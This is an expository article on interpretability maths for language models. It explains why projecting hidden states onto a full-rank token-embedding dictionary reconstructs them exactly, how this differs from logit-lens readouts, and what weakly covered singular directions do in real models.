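# Why projecting a language model's hidden states onto all its token embeddings loses nothing, and what changes when only k tokens are kept

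## Hidden states, token embeddings and three meanings of projection

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but its internal computation uses vectors. After each layer, the model has one vector for each position in the text, called the hidden state, made up of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. The model also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding. Researchers often try to interpret hidden states by expressing them in terms of token embeddings, hoping that words will be easier to understand than coordinates.

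The token embeddings of an ordinary language model span the space that its hidden states lie in, so any vector in that space, even random noise, can be written exactly as a combination of token embeddings. Replacing the hidden states with these combinations leaves the vectors unchanged, so the model performs as well as before, whatever the vectors encode. This result therefore does not show that the model thinks in words.

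Rewriting a hidden state with only a few token embeddings usually changes the vector, so if the model still performs well afterwards, that is an empirical finding. This case is easy to confuse with using all the embeddings, partly because people use "projection" for at least three different operations on a hidden state. Telling these operations apart requires some background on how a model gets from tokens to predictions.

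### From tokens to scores

Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list of V entries. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for much of this work, V is 50,257. An entry need not be a whole word, and one word can have several entries. For example, "Hello" is token 15,496 at the start of a text and 18,435 after a space, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page.

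The embedding matrix $E$ has d rows and V columns, where d is the width of the model, meaning the number of dimensions of its hidden state. Column t is the embedding of token t. When the model reads that token, it looks up the column, and the column becomes the starting value of the hidden state at that position. From there each layer makes two additions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write out the updates one by one. In the notation used here they add up, after L layers, to

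$$h^{L} = E_t + p + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left(a^{l} + f^{l}\right)$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of the attention block in layer l, which brings in information from other positions, and $f^l$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. The vector $p$ marks the position in the text. GPT-2 adds it at the start, but most newer models handle position inside the attention blocks, so their sum has no $p$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with two blocks each, so it makes 24 additions after the embedding. The input token's embedding is still a term in the final sum, though the other terms may cancel it or be much larger.

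To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has V rows and d columns. This gives one score (a logit) per token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In Modular's *Language model head*, a tutorial on building GPT-2, the model has 768 numbers per position in every block and produces 50,257 scores at the end. With 38.6 million weights, $W_U$ is the largest matrix in the model.

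One step comes in between. Just before $W_U$, the model normalises the hidden state. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root of its mean square and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_i = g_i \, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

GPT-2 uses an older variant of normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the d numbers beforehand and adds a learned vector afterwards. With either variant, the scores hardly depend on the length of the final hidden state, so doubling the vector barely changes the prediction. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity. The formulas below also omit it, so $h$ in $W_U h$ stands for the normalised state.

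Models with tied weights use a single matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, with $W_U = E^{\top}$. Untied models learn two separate matrices, so each token has one vector for being read and another for being predicted. Rebuilding a hidden state from token vectors in an untied model requires choosing between the two, so "the token embeddings" doesn't fully specify the dictionary. Some choice remains even in a tied model, because the factors $g_i$ stretch some dimensions relative to others before the model computes the scores. In effect, the model predicts with a rescaled copy of the embeddings it reads with.

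### How large V and d are

GPT-2 Small has V = 50,257 and d = 768, which are also the defaults in Hugging Face's configuration class. Current open models have larger vocabularies and widths. Qwen's configuration file for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B has V = 248,320, d = 4,096 and untied weights. A copy of the configuration for Google's Gemma 4 31B on Hugging Face has V = 262,144, d = 5,376 and tied weights. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) lists 1,410 million embedding parameters for that model, which agrees with the product of V and d, about 1,409 million. The defaults in NVIDIA's configuration class for DeepSeek V4 are V = 129,280 and d = 4,096.

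| Model | V | d | Tokens per dimension | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 | tied |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 248,320 | 4,096 | 61 | untied |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 5,376 | 49 | tied |

DeepSeek V4's defaults give about 32 tokens per dimension. So every one of these models has dozens of times more tokens than it needs to span its space, and this surplus makes the exact rewriting possible.

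Two details matter when building a dictionary from these matrices. Qwen's model card marks the figure of 248,320 as padded, which normally means that engineers rounded up the number of rows to suit the hardware, so some rows may not belong to any token. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have extra embeddings for every layer in addition to the ordinary ones, so each token has many vectors.

### Readout, full projection and token mixture

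The literature uses "project" loosely. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing $W_U$, calls multiplication by that matrix the output projection. Zhang and colleagues list "vocabulary projection" among the ways of locating information in a model. The word has a stricter meaning in geometry, where a projection takes a vector to a point in some set, usually the nearest one, and applying it again changes nothing. Of the three operations below, only the full projection meets that definition.

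**The readout** is the multiplication that the model itself performs at the end:

$$z = W_U h$$

The readout takes in the hidden state $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and returns $V$ scores, one per token. Each score is the dot product of $h$ with that token's row, so a high score can come from a row that points in a similar direction to $h$ or from a row that is long. Each score is computed without regard to the other tokens. If five tokens have nearly the same row and one scores high, all five do, although one would be enough to describe what they share with $h$. The readout does not rebuild $h$, and its scores are not the coefficients that would rebuild it.

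A readout's complete list of V scores normally determines the normalised state, because it gives tens of thousands of equations for a few hundred or a few thousand unknowns. People usually look at only the ten highest scores, which give ten equations, too few to determine the state.

**The full projection** looks for the combination of token vectors that comes closest to $h$. Write $D$ for the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and one column per token, which may be $E$ or $W_U^{\top}$. The coefficients $c$ can be any real numbers, positive or negative:

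$$\hat{h} = D c^{*}, \qquad c^{*} = \arg\min_{c} \lVert h - D c \rVert^{2}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \hat{h} = D D^{+} h$$

$D^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a standard matrix that solves this kind of least-squares problem. When many sets of coefficients fit equally well, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. The operation takes the d numbers in $h$ and returns the d numbers of the nearest point to $h$ in the span of the dictionary. The span is the set of all vectors made by multiplying the columns by numbers and adding the results. When the span is the whole space, the nearest point to $h$ is $h$ itself, as the next section proves. The researcher in the opening example performed this operation.

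**The token mixture** starts with a readout and then goes back to vectors:

$$m = E \, \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

This projection turns the d numbers in $h$ into V probabilities, then uses them as weights to average the token embeddings. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The result is also a vector of d numbers, but in general it differs from $h$. Because it is an average of input embeddings, a model can take it as its next input in place of an ordinary token. This is one way to make a latent token, which is a reasoning step that a model feeds back to itself as a vector without writing it out.

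A toy model shows how much the three meanings of projection can differ. It has d = 2 and three tokens with tied weights, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The hidden state is h = (2, 1), and we ignore normalisation.

- The readout returns the scores 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Used as coefficients, these would give 2A + B + 3C = (5, 4), which is nowhere near h.
- The full projection returns (2, 1), exactly h. The pseudoinverse gets there with the coefficients 1, 0 and 1, that is A + C. But 2A + B gives the same vector, and so does 3A + 2B − C.
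- The token mixture turns the scores into the probabilities 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 and returns about (0.91, 0.76).

There is no unique set of tokens that h "consists of", even in this example with only one more token than dimensions. B is absent from one exact rewriting of h and present in two others, and C has a negative coefficient in the last one.

| Operation | Formula | Takes in | Returns | In GPT-2 Small |
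|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | $W_U h$ | a hidden state | one score per token | 768 numbers to 50,257 |
| Full projection | $D D^{+} h$ | a hidden state | the nearest point in the span of the dictionary | 768 numbers to 768 |
| Token mixture | $E\,\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$ | a hidden state | a weighted average of token embeddings | 768 numbers to 768 |

A result from Kadav and colleagues gives another reason to distinguish readouts from reconstructions. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the same vector $a$ from every row of $W_U$ subtracts $a^{\top}h$ from every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kadav and colleagues checked this on seven models before compressing them. Where the scores go straight into softmax, the shifted matrix reproduced the original predictions almost to the limit of numerical precision. Gemma 4 first passes its scores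 through a curve that flattens extreme values, so they had to add a correction. Because the shift changes the rows of $W_U$, two models can make identical predictions with different unembedding vectors, and reconstructing $h$ from a few of those rows will generally give different results in the two models.

### The logit lens

The best-known readout is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The model applies $W_U$ only to the last layer's hidden state, but the hidden states in the middle have the same width, so $W_U$ can be applied to them too. nostalgebraist did this with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and printed the top-scoring token at each layer. In the early layers the tokens were often nonsense. In later layers they became rough guesses at the next word and then improved, often coming close to the final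 prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for instance, the top token was "million" for some layers and a comma at the last one (the actual next word was "billion"). The states almost never looked like the input token, even after only a layer or two. The readout returns top tokens for any vector, even a random one, so the experiment was informative because the tokens made sense and converged on the model's actual output. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens extracts some of the information in a hidden state, and that there is probably more that token scores do not show.

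The method assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. nostalgebraist pointed out that this need not hold. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. No information would be lost, because later layers could account for the rotation, but multiplying a middle state by $W_U$ would produce gibberish. There is reason to expect rough agreement between layers in real models, because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither fact guarantees agreement for a particular layer of a particular model. The Jacobian lens, a later readout that uses the derivatives of the remaining layers, is an attempt to avoid the assumption. A full projection would still lose nothing after the rotation, since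 the rotated state still lies in the span of the token embeddings.

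## Why projecting onto all token embeddings changes nothing

Projecting a hidden state $h$ onto all the token embeddings returns $h$ unchanged whenever the embeddings span the hidden space. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra and uses only one fact about the model, the rank of its embedding matrix $E$. The result therefore doesn't depend on language, training or how the model computed $h$.

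### The proof

The rank of $E$ is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Each column has d numbers, so the rank can't exceed d. Suppose it equals d.

1. Pick d linearly independent columns. In a space of d dimensions, d independent vectors form a basis, so every vector in the space is a combination of them. Give the remaining V − d tokens the coefficient zero, and $h$ is an exact combination of token embeddings.
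2. The d by d matrix $EE^{\top}$ has an inverse. Suppose it sent some vector $x$ to zero. Then $x^{\top}EE^{\top}x = \lVert E^{\top}x \rVert^2$ would be zero too, so $x$ would have a dot product of zero with every token embedding. But $x$ is itself a combination of token embeddings, so its dot product with itself would also be zero, and only the zero vector has that property. A square matrix that sends nothing but zero to zero has an inverse.
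3. The pseudoinverse of $E$ therefore takes the simple form $E^{+} = E^{\top}(EE^{\top})^{-1}$, and

$$E E^{+} h = EE^{\top}(EE^{\top})^{-1}h = h$$

So the projection matrix $EE^{+}$ is the identity matrix, and the computed projection of $h$ differs from $h$ only by rounding error. The same proof works for the rows of $W_U$ or any other dictionary of rank d.

Full rank is also necessary for the projection to preserve every possible state. If the rank is below d, some non-zero vector is perpendicular to every token embedding, so the projection sends that vector to zero.

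### One vector, many exact answers

The coefficients from the pseudoinverse are

$$c^{*} = E^{\top}(EE^{\top})^{-1}h$$

The coefficients $c^{*}$ are one of infinitely many solutions. If the token embeddings weighted by a list of coefficients $n$ sum to zero, so that $En = 0$, then $c^{*} + n$ also rebuilds $h$ exactly. These lists form a space of V − d dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, that gives 50,257 − 768 = 49,489 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the vector they rebuild.

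Of all the exact answers, $c^{*}$ has the smallest sum of squares. Its dot product with any such $n$ is $h^{\top}(EE^{\top})^{-1}En$, which is zero because $En$ is zero. The two are therefore perpendicular, and by Pythagoras the sum of squares of $c^{*} + n$ is that of $c^{*}$ plus that of $n$. Choosing the smallest answer is a sensible convention for numerical work, but there is no reason to expect it to pick out the words a model is "using". It tends to spread small weights over many tokens. If two tokens had identical embeddings, it would give both the same coefficient, even if only one of them had anything to do with the text.

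The toy model from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Let its three tokens stand for words, with "cat" = (1, 0), "tax" = (0, 1) and "blue" = (1, 1), and let the hidden state be h = (3, 1). Then

$$EE^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (EE^{\top})^{-1}h = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5/3 \\ -1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

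Taking the dot product of this last vector with each token's embedding gives the minimum-norm coefficients, which are 5/3 for "cat", −1/3 for "tax" and 4/3 for "blue". They reproduce the original coordinates, since 5/3 + 4/3 = 3 and −1/3 + 4/3 = 1.

Here V − d is 1, so the exact answers form a line. Give "blue" any coefficient s, and "cat" must get 3 − s and "tax" 1 − s. Four points on the line:

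| "cat" | "tax" | "blue" | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 4.67 |
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 13 |

All four rows describe the same two numbers, and every later layer would process them identically. Yet reading each row as the meaning of the state would give four different interpretations. In the first, the state is mostly about cats, with some tax. In the second, it has nothing to do with tax, and in the last, it has nothing to do with cats and is strongly opposed to tax. Each of the three words is missing from one of the exact answers, so none is necessary.

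The readout scores "cat" 3, "tax" 1 and "blue" 4, so its top token is "blue", while the largest minimum-norm coefficient belongs to "cat". The two can differ because the minimum-norm coefficients correct for the overlap between token vectors. With tied weights and normalisation left out, the readout is $E^{\top}h$, and $c^{*}$ makes this correction with an extra factor, $(EE^{\top})^{-1}$, between $E^{\top}$ and $h$.

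### Why the test cannot fail

Replacing a model's hidden states with their full projections leaves the vectors unchanged, so the model's scores on any task stay the same. Several variations on this experiment would give the same result, which shows how little the result depends on words.

Any d tokens with linearly independent embeddings are enough to rebuild every hidden state exactly, even if none of those tokens occurs in the text or has any connection with it. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768, about 1.5% of the vocabulary. In the toy model, "tax" and "blue" alone rebuild (3, 1), even if the text was about a cat. With exactly d such tokens, the coefficients for each state are unique, but they depend on which tokens the researcher chose.

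The proof holds for every $h$, so the projection returns a vector of random numbers, or a hidden state from a different model of the same width, as exactly as it returns the model's own hidden states.

A matrix of the same shape filled with independent draws from a normal distribution has rank d with probability 1. It therefore also gives a perfect reconstruction, even though its columns have no relation to any token. A model's embeddings at the start of training give a perfect reconstruction too.

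Suppose the real embeddings stay the same but their word labels are shuffled at random, so that the vector for "cat" is now labeled "tax". The span doesn't change, and neither does $EE^{\top}$, which is a sum over all tokens in any order. Each vector therefore keeps its minimum-norm coefficient, and only the word attached to it changes. The reconstruction error is zero with either labeling, so it can't be used to check whether the labels are correct.

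An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Exact reconstruction is certain whether or not hidden states have a readable structure in terms of words, so it is no evidence either way, however many states or tasks the researcher adds. The experiment can still reveal a bug in the code or show that $E$ lacks full rank, but it's easier to compute the rank directly, without running the model on any text.

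The coefficients $c^{*}$ contain everything that $h$ contains, because they are another set of coordinates for the same vector, with $V$ numbers in place of $d$. Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w$ detects past tense from $h$. A classifier with weights $E^{\top}w$ gives identical outputs on the coefficients, because $w^{\top}h = w^{\top}Ec^{*}$. Decoding past tense from the coefficients is therefore no more evidence of word-like structure than decoding it from $h$. Anyone who claims that particular coefficients matter needs a reason to prefer them over all the others that fit, and the reconstruction doesn't provide one.

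The same caution applies to other work that uses spans of token vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, notes that the lens's token vectors may span the whole space, in which case decompositions into them are not unique. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) defines a latent token as a vector in the linear span of the embeddings. If those embeddings have full rank, every vector in the space meets this definition.

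### Rank checks on real models

Everything so far assumes that the token embedding matrix has rank d. The rank would be lower only if all V token vectors lay exactly in a subspace of at most d − 1 dimensions. Randomly initialised vectors essentially never do, so training would have to push tens of thousands of them into the same subspace. Rank d is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and we can check it by measuring the available matrices.

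The usual tool is the singular value decomposition. It finds d perpendicular directions in the hidden space and gives each one a non-negative number, the singular value, that measures how far the token vectors extend along it when all of them count together. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDecode*, a paper on speeding up text generation, counted them for the output matrix $W_U$ of three models:

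| Model | V | d | Non-zero singular values | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.45 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 32,016 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 1.10 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.84 |

All three have full rank, and their smallest singular values are far too large to be rounding error. CodeLlama-34B is the most informative case because its token vectors span the space even though it has fewer than four tokens per dimension, while the models compared earlier have dozens. The measurement covers only $W_U$, so anyone who builds the dictionary from $E$ in a model with untied weights should check $E$ too.

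Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined $W_U$ in ten models after multiplying in the factors $g_i$ from the final normalisation. Xu found no singular values near zero in the seven Pythia models or Llama-3.1-8B. (For Pythia this covers d − 1 directions, because the normalisation subtracts the mean, which removes one direction before $W_U$ acts.) Qwen3-8B has two near-zero singular values and Qwen3-1.7B has three, which Xu traced to a few coordinates where $g_i$ is itself close to zero. As long as these singular values aren't exactly zero, the projection still returns $h$, though possibly with very large coefficients. Because the rescaling causes these small values, including the normalisation factors in a Qwen3 dictionary can make it nearly rank-deficient.

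The evidence is less clear for GPT-2 Small, the model in many of the examples here. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the widths of models from their outputs alone. They sent each model thousands of random prompts, stacked the resulting lists of scores into a matrix, and counted its singular values before a sudden drop in size. Every list of scores is $W_U h$ for some $h$, so the rank of the matrix can't exceed the rank of $W_U$ or the number of independent directions that the hidden states fill. A count equal to the full width therefore implies that $W_U$ has full rank. They got the full width for Pythia-6.9B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, and one less than the width for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, all within a margin of one or two. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768.

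To find out why, they examined the model's final hidden states directly on 10,000 queries. At the default numerical precision, the states spanned only 757 dimensions. At a higher precision (64 bits per number), they spanned all 768, but the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the others. This result describes the hidden states and doesn't show that $E$ has a rank of 757. The projection would still work if the states were confined to 757 dimensions, since a dictionary that spans all 768 also covers any subspace of them. If $E$ itself had a rank of 757, the exact solutions for a state in its span would form a family of 49,500 dimensions instead of 49,489, and the projection would lose part of any state outside the span. Computing the eigenvalues of the 768 by 768 matrix $EE^{\top}$ in high precision shows the rank of $E$ for any particular copy of the weights.

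### When the projection does lose something

The proof fails if the dictionary's rank r is below d, which can happen in a few ordinary ways. In that case, the projection keeps the part of $h$ that lies in the dictionary's span and removes the part perpendicular to it.

The simplest case in which the token vectors fail to span the space is a vocabulary smaller than the model's width. A model that reads raw bytes needs only 256 tokens plus perhaps a few special markers, and a character-level model of English may need fewer. If such a model has a width of 768, its token vectors span at most about a third of the dimensions. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) trains a small ten-layer transformer on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, in versions whose final vectors have 64 and 128 dimensions. The tokens can span the space in the 64-dimensional version, but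 they miss at least 24 dimensions in the 128-dimensional one.

Other models may have a large vocabulary but a low-rank embedding matrix by design. To save memory, an engineer can factorise the matrix as $E = AB$, where $A$ is d by r and $B$ is r by V. Each token then has a short vector of r numbers, which $A$ expands to the full width, so the rank of $E$ is at most r however many tokens there are. *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021), which studies how a small vocabulary or a low-rank embedding limits self-attention, uses a simpler construction in one of its proofs. Its embedding matrix has at most r non-zero rows, so every token embedding, and therefore every combination of them, is zero in the other coordinates.

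A researcher can also cause the loss deliberately by projecting onto a chosen subset of tokens, such as the 500 most common English words. The embeddings of fewer than d tokens can never span the space. Those of more than d tokens usually do, though not always, because a thousand vectors can all lie in a 700-dimensional subspace.

In all these cases, unlike before, the result depends on which layer the hidden state comes from. Right after the embedding step, ignoring any position vector, a single token's embedding reconstructs the hidden state exactly, whatever the rank of the embedding matrix. Later blocks add vectors that can point in any direction in the d-dimensional space, so the hidden state may leave the span of the token embeddings.

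When the token embeddings span only r of the d dimensions, the experiment can give more than one result. A random vector, equally likely to point in any direction, keeps on average r/d of its squared length when projected onto r dimensions fixed in advance. For 256 dimensions out of 768, this is one third. If a byte-level model's real states kept 80%, they would lie much closer to the span of its token embeddings than chance predicts, and if they kept 20%, they would lie farther from it than chance predicts. Neither result would show that the states are readable, and part of any excess over one third could come from the input embedding, which is still a term in the sum that makes up each state. But either result would reveal something about the states, whereas exact reconstruction with a full-rank dictionary does not, because it works for any vector.

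The proof also assumes that the coefficients can be any real numbers, positive or negative. Restricting them can lose information even when the dictionary has full rank.

### Why a readout can fail where reconstruction cannot

The logit lens also relates a hidden state to the whole vocabulary, and people treat its results as evidence. So using all V tokens isn't what makes the full projection uninformative.

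*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the final hidden state $h$ can be recovered up to a linear transformation even after softmax turns the complete list of scores into probabilities. Dividing the probabilities of d tokens by the probability of a reference token cancels the softmax denominator. The logarithm of each ratio is the difference of two scores, which is a linear function of $h$. If the differences between the d token vectors and the reference token's vector are linearly independent, these d numbers determine $h$. A random state could be recovered the same way, so recovering the state from the complete list of scores, like recovering it from the full projection, is not evidence that the state is interpretable.

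The logit lens is interesting because of a further claim, that the few highest-scoring tokens fit the text. This claim can be false. A random vector's top ten tokens would have no particular connection with the prompt, and shuffling the token labels would produce ten arbitrary words, although the full projection would still lose nothing. The lens also fails on real hidden states. nostalgebraist often got nonsense from GPT-2's early layers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that even the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, gives noisy and largely uninterpretable lists in roughly the first third of a model. A full projection is exact in those same layers. Because the top-token list can fail to make sense, a sensible list in a later layer gives some information about the hidden state.

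A bad list of tokens is weak evidence that a state lacks content, since the layer may use different coordinates from the final layer, as in nostalgebraist's rotation example. Zhang and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

The full-rank result applies to the d-dimensional space of hidden states, which the token vectors of an ordinary model span. In the V-dimensional space of score lists, the lists that the model can produce all lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. In the toy model, "blue" is the sum of "cat" and "tax", so its score is always the sum of theirs. No hidden state can therefore give "cat", "tax" and "blue" the scores 1, 1 and 0, and the nearest scores a state can produce are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*, the documentation of a software library for readouts, calls this limit by its common name, the softmax bottleneck. Because of this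 limit, the library's function for turning scores back into a hidden state searches for the state whose predictions are closest, and the match is generally only approximate.

Wei and colleagues appear to have mixed up the two spaces in the proof that accompanies their rank check. They wanted to give middle layers their own output matrices without storing a full one for each, so they multiplied $W_U$ by a small trainable matrix of size d by d. They claim in a lemma that this can produce any V by d matrix, because $W_U$ has full rank and projecting onto its column space therefore changes nothing. But that column space has only d of the V dimensions of score space, and the columns of an arbitrary V by d matrix need not lie in it. The small matrix also has too few entries to generate every possible output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B it has about 17 million, while a full output matrix has about 525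 million. The measured ranks don't depend on the lemma.

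## Directions the embeddings cover only weakly

The exactness proof requires only that the embedding matrix have full rank, and a singular value of 0.001 counts towards the rank as much as one of 100. But a real model's token vectors extend much farther in some directions than in others, and computers round numbers, so a projection that is exact in theory can lose part of a hidden state in practice. The weakly covered directions also barely show up in a readout, even when the model depends on them.

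### Singular values and effective rank

The singular value $\sigma_i$ of a direction $u_i$, a vector of length 1, combines its dot products with all the token vectors $D_t$ in the dictionary:

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{V} (u_i \cdot D_t)^2}$$

If the dictionary comes from $W_U$, moving the hidden state one unit along $u_i$ changes the list of V scores by a vector of length $\sigma_i$. Reconstruction works the other way round. The smallest coefficients that rebuild $u_i$ have length $1/\sigma_i$, and for a whole state

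$$c^{*} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i \cdot h}{\sigma_i}\, v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a list of V coefficients with length 1. So a direction with a small singular value barely affects the scores and needs large coefficients to rebuild.

Effective rank summarises how evenly the singular values are spread. A common definition turns them into shares and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

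$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If all d singular values are equal, the effective rank is d, and if one dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*, plotted the singular values of several language models' embedding matrices. They found that the values fall quickly and that the effective ranks are far below the maximum, and concluded that the embeddings occupy "only a low-dimensional subspace". Taken literally, this doesn't follow, because the embeddings span the whole space if all the singular values are above zero, however steeply they fall.

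Effective rank also depends heavily on the definition used. Suppose a matrix of token vectors has 4,096 singular values, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1. The entropy formula gives an effective rank of about 3,759. Another common formula, $(\sum_i \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4$, gives about 2, even though the token vectors cover 4,095 of the directions equally well.

Some real spectra look a little like this. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the $W_U$ of LLaMa2 13B has a single large singular value, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. Its direction mostly tracks how common each token is. In the same model's $E$, the largest value is only twice the next one, and more of the values after it are relatively large. The ordinary rank of $W_U$ is the number of independent directions available for choosing tokens.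 *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) uses the effective rank for this number, but the effective rank describes how unequal the directions' singular values are.

### What rounding and truncation do to the projection

Take a model with d = 2 and two tokens that mean nearly the same thing:

$$\text{“color”} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\ 0.01), \qquad \text{“colour”} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\ -0.01)$$

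The singular values are 1 along the horizontal axis and 0.01 along the vertical axis. The rank is 2, but the entropy formula gives an effective rank of 1.06. Let the hidden state be h = (1, 1), which has half of its squared length in the weak vertical direction.

In exact arithmetic the projection returns (1, 1), with coefficients of 71.42 for "color" and −70.00 for "colour". The coefficients are this large because the two tokens differ only slightly. Moving one unit vertically takes about 70 copies of their difference, and the horizontal parts of those copies have to cancel.

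Rounding disturbs that cancellation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the coefficients round to 71.5 and −70, which gives a reconstruction of about (1.06, 1.00). Rounding changed the larger coefficient by only about 0.1%, but the horizontal coordinate is now off by 6%. The error is in the direction that the tokens cover well, because the large coefficients almost cancel there.

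Software often avoids large coefficients by treating small singular values as zero. The projection then keeps only the directions above some cutoff τ:

$$\hat h_{\tau} = \sum_{i:\ \sigma_i > \tau} (u_i \cdot h)\, u_i$$

With a cutoff of 0.05, the example returns (1, 0) and loses half of h's squared length. The operation still projects h, but onto a smaller space than the span of the token embeddings.

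The default cutoff can be high when the vocabulary is large. PyTorch, the library most researchers use for this work, multiplies the largest singular value by the longer side of the matrix and by the relative precision of the number format. At 32 bits per number, the cutoff is 0.6% of the largest singular value for GPT-2 Small and 3.1% for Gemma 4 31B, so a direction whose singular value is 1% of the largest would be kept with GPT-2's vocabulary but dropped with Gemma's. If a model performs worse after a projection that should lose nothing, the cutoff is one of the first things to check. Computing the pseudoinverse at 64 bits lowers the default cutoff to a tiny fraction of a percent and makes the rounding error negligible for any ordinary embedding matrix.

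### Inside the span but nearly invisible

In the same example with tied weights, the state (1, 1) gives "color" a score of 0.714 and "colour" a score of 0.700, which softmax turns into probabilities of 50.4% and 49.6%. Removing the state's component in the weak direction leaves (1, 0), which gives each token exactly 50%. This removes half of the state's squared length but changes each probability by less than half a percentage point. The weak direction is still in the span of the embeddings, so an exact reconstruction preserves it.

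A weak direction can still matter to the model because the attention and feed-forward blocks in later layers have their own weights, which can respond strongly to a direction that $W_U$ barely responds to. Even after the last block, a weak direction can affect the output through normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied this effect in GPT-2 Small, where the singular values of $W_U$ drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. The paper examined six neurons (single units in the last feed-forward block) with large output weights that lie almost entirely in those last directions.

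These neurons hardly change the scores directly, but they make the hidden state longer, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a state of length 10 gives a length of 14.1. After normalisation, the original part is 71% as long as it would have been without the added vector. A gap of 4 between two tokens' scores therefore shrinks to 2.8, and the odds between them fall from about 55 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The model becomes less confident, but its top token usually stays the same.

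To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, with and without holding the normalisation scale constant. The two measurements were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. The team found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

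### Removing the weak directions from real models

Cancedda's 2024 study was an early attempt to find out what the weak directions do across a whole model. It covered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMa2, before instruction tuning. Cancedda used "dark" for the subspace spanned by the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in $W_U$, which is 256 of the 5,120 dimensions in the 13B model. Cancedda initially guessed that a model might store long-range information there, where it wouldn't interfere with predicting the next token.

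Cancedda sorted the directions by singular value, split them into 20 equal bands and deleted some bands from the hidden states after a chosen layer. Cancedda then ran the rest of the model as usual and measured its average loss on 405 English web texts (about 13,000 tokens). The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

In the 13B model, filtering out even a small share of the most weakly covered directions after layer 3 raised the loss considerably. When Cancedda filtered only the output of that layer's feed-forward block, the loss stayed high until the last 5% of directions were restored. With 10% of directions filtered out after layer 3, the model responded to one prompt about grizzly bears with strings of letters and numbers.

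The main cause is the attention sink. The attention weights of each head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to that head. In LLaMa2 models, it mostly goes to the special token that begins every text. In the 13B model, the feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a very long vector to that token's hidden state, almost entirely in the dark subspace. Heads can identify the token by this vector, which hardly changes the next-token scores.

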